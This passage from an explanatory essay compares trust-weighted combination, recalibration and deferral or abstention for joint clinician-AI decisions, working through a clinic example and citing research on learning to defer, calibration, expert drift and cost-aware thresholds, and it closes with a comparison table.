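Discovering the overconfidence requires the true diagnoses of patients about whom the AI was confident, and under either scheme the clinician may never have seen those patients. Checking just 20 of them can reveal overconfidence this large. The overconfident AI would make four errors on average, whereas an AI that was right 95% of the time would have less than a 2% chance of making at least four.

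Fitting a single correction for all confidence levels takes few labelled examples, but adding more can't make the correction accurate at every level. In Kerrigan and colleagues' test of one image classifier on mildly distorted pictures, temperature scaling with ten labelled pictures reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 7.4 to 4.6 percentage points. With 5,000 labelled pictures, the gap was still 4.5 points.

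### Deferral as weighting with weights of 0 and 1

If a combined decision is

human's weight × human's judgement + AI's weight × AI's judgement,

deferral is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the other is 0. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, use this connection to train a deferral system. Their system starts with a list of zeros and ones that selects a committee from several human experts and a classifier. To make training easier, they let each entry take any value between 0 and 1, so that it becomes a weight. Training then shifts weight towards the experts who were right on similar cases.

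Weighting does better in the clinic because it sets the weights after the clinician has reported whether she is sure, while a router has to choose before she has looked at the case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) likewise describes the hard task as deciding when to defer without seeing the expert's private information. Deferral could also reach 86.25% in the clinic if the clinician returned the cases she was unsure about to the AI. Graded weights alone don't explain the advantage of weighting, because with two judges and an even prior, the one with the larger weight always decides.

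For estimates of a quantity, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, connect deferral and weighting with one formula:

final estimate = expert's estimate + correction(expert's estimate − AI's estimate).

If the correction is always zero, the formula is ordinary deferral. If the correction removes 40% of the difference between the expert's answer and the AI's, the result is a weighted average, 0.6 × expert + 0.4 × AI. The correction can also remove a constant bias, such as when a weather forecaster's temperatures are always too high. The system chooses an expert and a correction before it pays for the answer, then applies the correction when the answer arrives. On four test datasets, it had a lower total of squared error and fees than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. It needs the true outcome after every case, and it assumes that asking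 the expert doesn't affect the outcome.

Abstention is even more restricted than deferral. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), the preprint in which Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, shows that abstention is the special case of deferral in which every handover to a human carries the same penalty.

### Calibration as a condition on the inputs

Calibration requires the AI's stated odds to match its record, so that the weighted sum starts from correct figures, but it does not combine the AI's judgement with the clinician's. In the example, recalibration leaves the AI's own accuracy at 75%, because the AI favours the same answer at 80% as at 95%. Recalibration raises accuracy only when the clinician's judgement is also in the sum, because it then determines whose answer prevails when she and the AI disagree.

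Calibrating each input separately doesn't ensure that the sum is calibrated. Suppose a clinician is sure, the AI is 70% confident, and they share so much evidence that whenever the AI is right, so is she. When they agree, adding their log-odds gives a 93% probability that they are right, but they are right in only 82% of those cases. Human-alignment is a further condition on how the two confidence levels jointly relate to the outcome.

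### Overlap, changed conditions and unequal costs

The clinician and the AI may also find the same cases easy. If she is sure about exactly the patients for whom the AI is 95% confident, deferral gives her the 200 patients she is unsure about. Deferral's accuracy is then (95 + 65)/2 = 80%, worse than the AI alone. The weighted rule follows the AI for every patient and gets 82.5%. If she is instead sure about exactly the patients the AI is unsure about, both methods reach 90%.

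In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found something close to the unfavourable pattern. They compared GPT-5-mini with online participants on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, people without assistance were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%, so giving all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy. They tested routing rules that included thresholds on the AI's confidence and a rule that followed whichever party had the higher calibrated confidence. A log-odds sum makes the same choice when two judges answer a yes-or-no question.

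Combining the judgements raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, although the researchers set aside 40% of the data for calibration and choosing thresholds. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. The model's confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers, so it did little to identify those questions. The participants were not specialists, and experts with information of their own might have added more.

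Changed conditions can affect the person as well as the AI. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes an expert's abilities stay constant. In the example, deferring to the clinician becomes worse than using the AI alone if her accuracy on the uncertain cases falls from 75% to below 70%. The weighted rule would adjust if she reported being unsure more often, but not if she didn't notice the decline.

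A clinic can also lose a guarantee when the data change. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows how to choose a threshold that limits the error rate among answered cases. To keep this rate at or below 5%, the method scores a wrong answer as 1, a right answer as 0 and an abstention as 0.05, and keeps the expected score at or below 0.05. The original AI meets this limit on answers it gives with 95% confidence. The overconfident AI gets 20% of such answers wrong, so a threshold chosen from the old records would no longer guarantee the 5% limit.

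When misses and false alarms are not equally harmful, each method needs a different change. If a miss is as bad as four false alarms, the total harm from errors with the original AI and clinician, measured in false alarms, is 150 under deferral and 137.5 under weighting. The weighted rule needs only a new decision threshold. Treating whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20% lowers its total harm to 101. Deferral needs a separate threshold for each AI answer, so that the clinic accepts "disease" at either confidence level and hands over only the "no disease" answers with 70% confidence. This lowers its total harm to 102.5 and requires the clinician for 100 patients, while the weighted rule requires her for all 200 whom the AI considers healthy. Deferral is therefore the better choice unless her time costs almost nothing.

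In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) derive such thresholds for a classifier that predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. They assume that a missed warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If reviewers are always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "too warm" when its chance of being wrong exceeds 33%.

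Yu and colleagues also tried to estimate the classifier's errors from six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models. This ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's confidence did, but it took 0.567 reviews per day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule. The estimate had to be accurate near a risk of 1%, and the researchers had only 1,195 days of data to fit it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) similarly notes that simple confidence thresholds often do as well as more complex changes to training.

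Yu and colleagues added a check that sends a case to review if its measurements look unlike the training data. At ten other river stations, the check flagged every case. Reviewing every case had the lowest cost at eight of them, but only if reviewers were always right and had unlimited time.

Human workload can also change abruptly. In the example, raising the threshold from just below 95% to just above it increases the share of patients handed over from half to all. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports similar jumps with medical images, where small changes in the threshold sometimes sent every case to a person. A clinic that learns a router from data may have to retrain it when the price of a review changes. The guarantees in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) each hold for one fixed price, although the method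 also worked well in experiments that didn't fix the price in advance.

| | Trust-weighted rule | Recalibrating the AI | Abstention or deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Both parties' judgements on the same past cases, with true answers | The AI's past outputs, with true answers | The AI's past outputs with true answers; for deferral, the human's too |
| Human confidence | Necessary for beating deferral in the example | Necessary only for human-alignment | Not necessary |
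| Labels for recalibration | A few for one trust factor, more for a factor at each level | A few for temperature scaling, more for each level | None if the AI's answers stay on the right side of the threshold |
| Human work | Every case where the person could change the decision | None by itself | Every case that the threshold or router hands over |
| Guarantee | At least as accurate as either party, if the weights are right for both the evidence and its overlap | Stated probabilities match frequencies on average | A limit on errors among answered cases, if new cases resemble old ones |
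| Failure under overlap | Counts shared evidence twice | Calibrated inputs can still give a miscalibrated sum | Hands over cases that are hard for both |
| Failure under changed conditions | Keeps outdated weights | Applies an outdated correction | Keeps cases the AI now gets wrong, or sends them to a person who has become less accurate |
| Failure under unequal error costs | Wrong decisions if the decision threshold stays at 50% | None in the probabilities, but they don't set the decision threshold | Wrong cases handed over if both AI answers have the same threshold |
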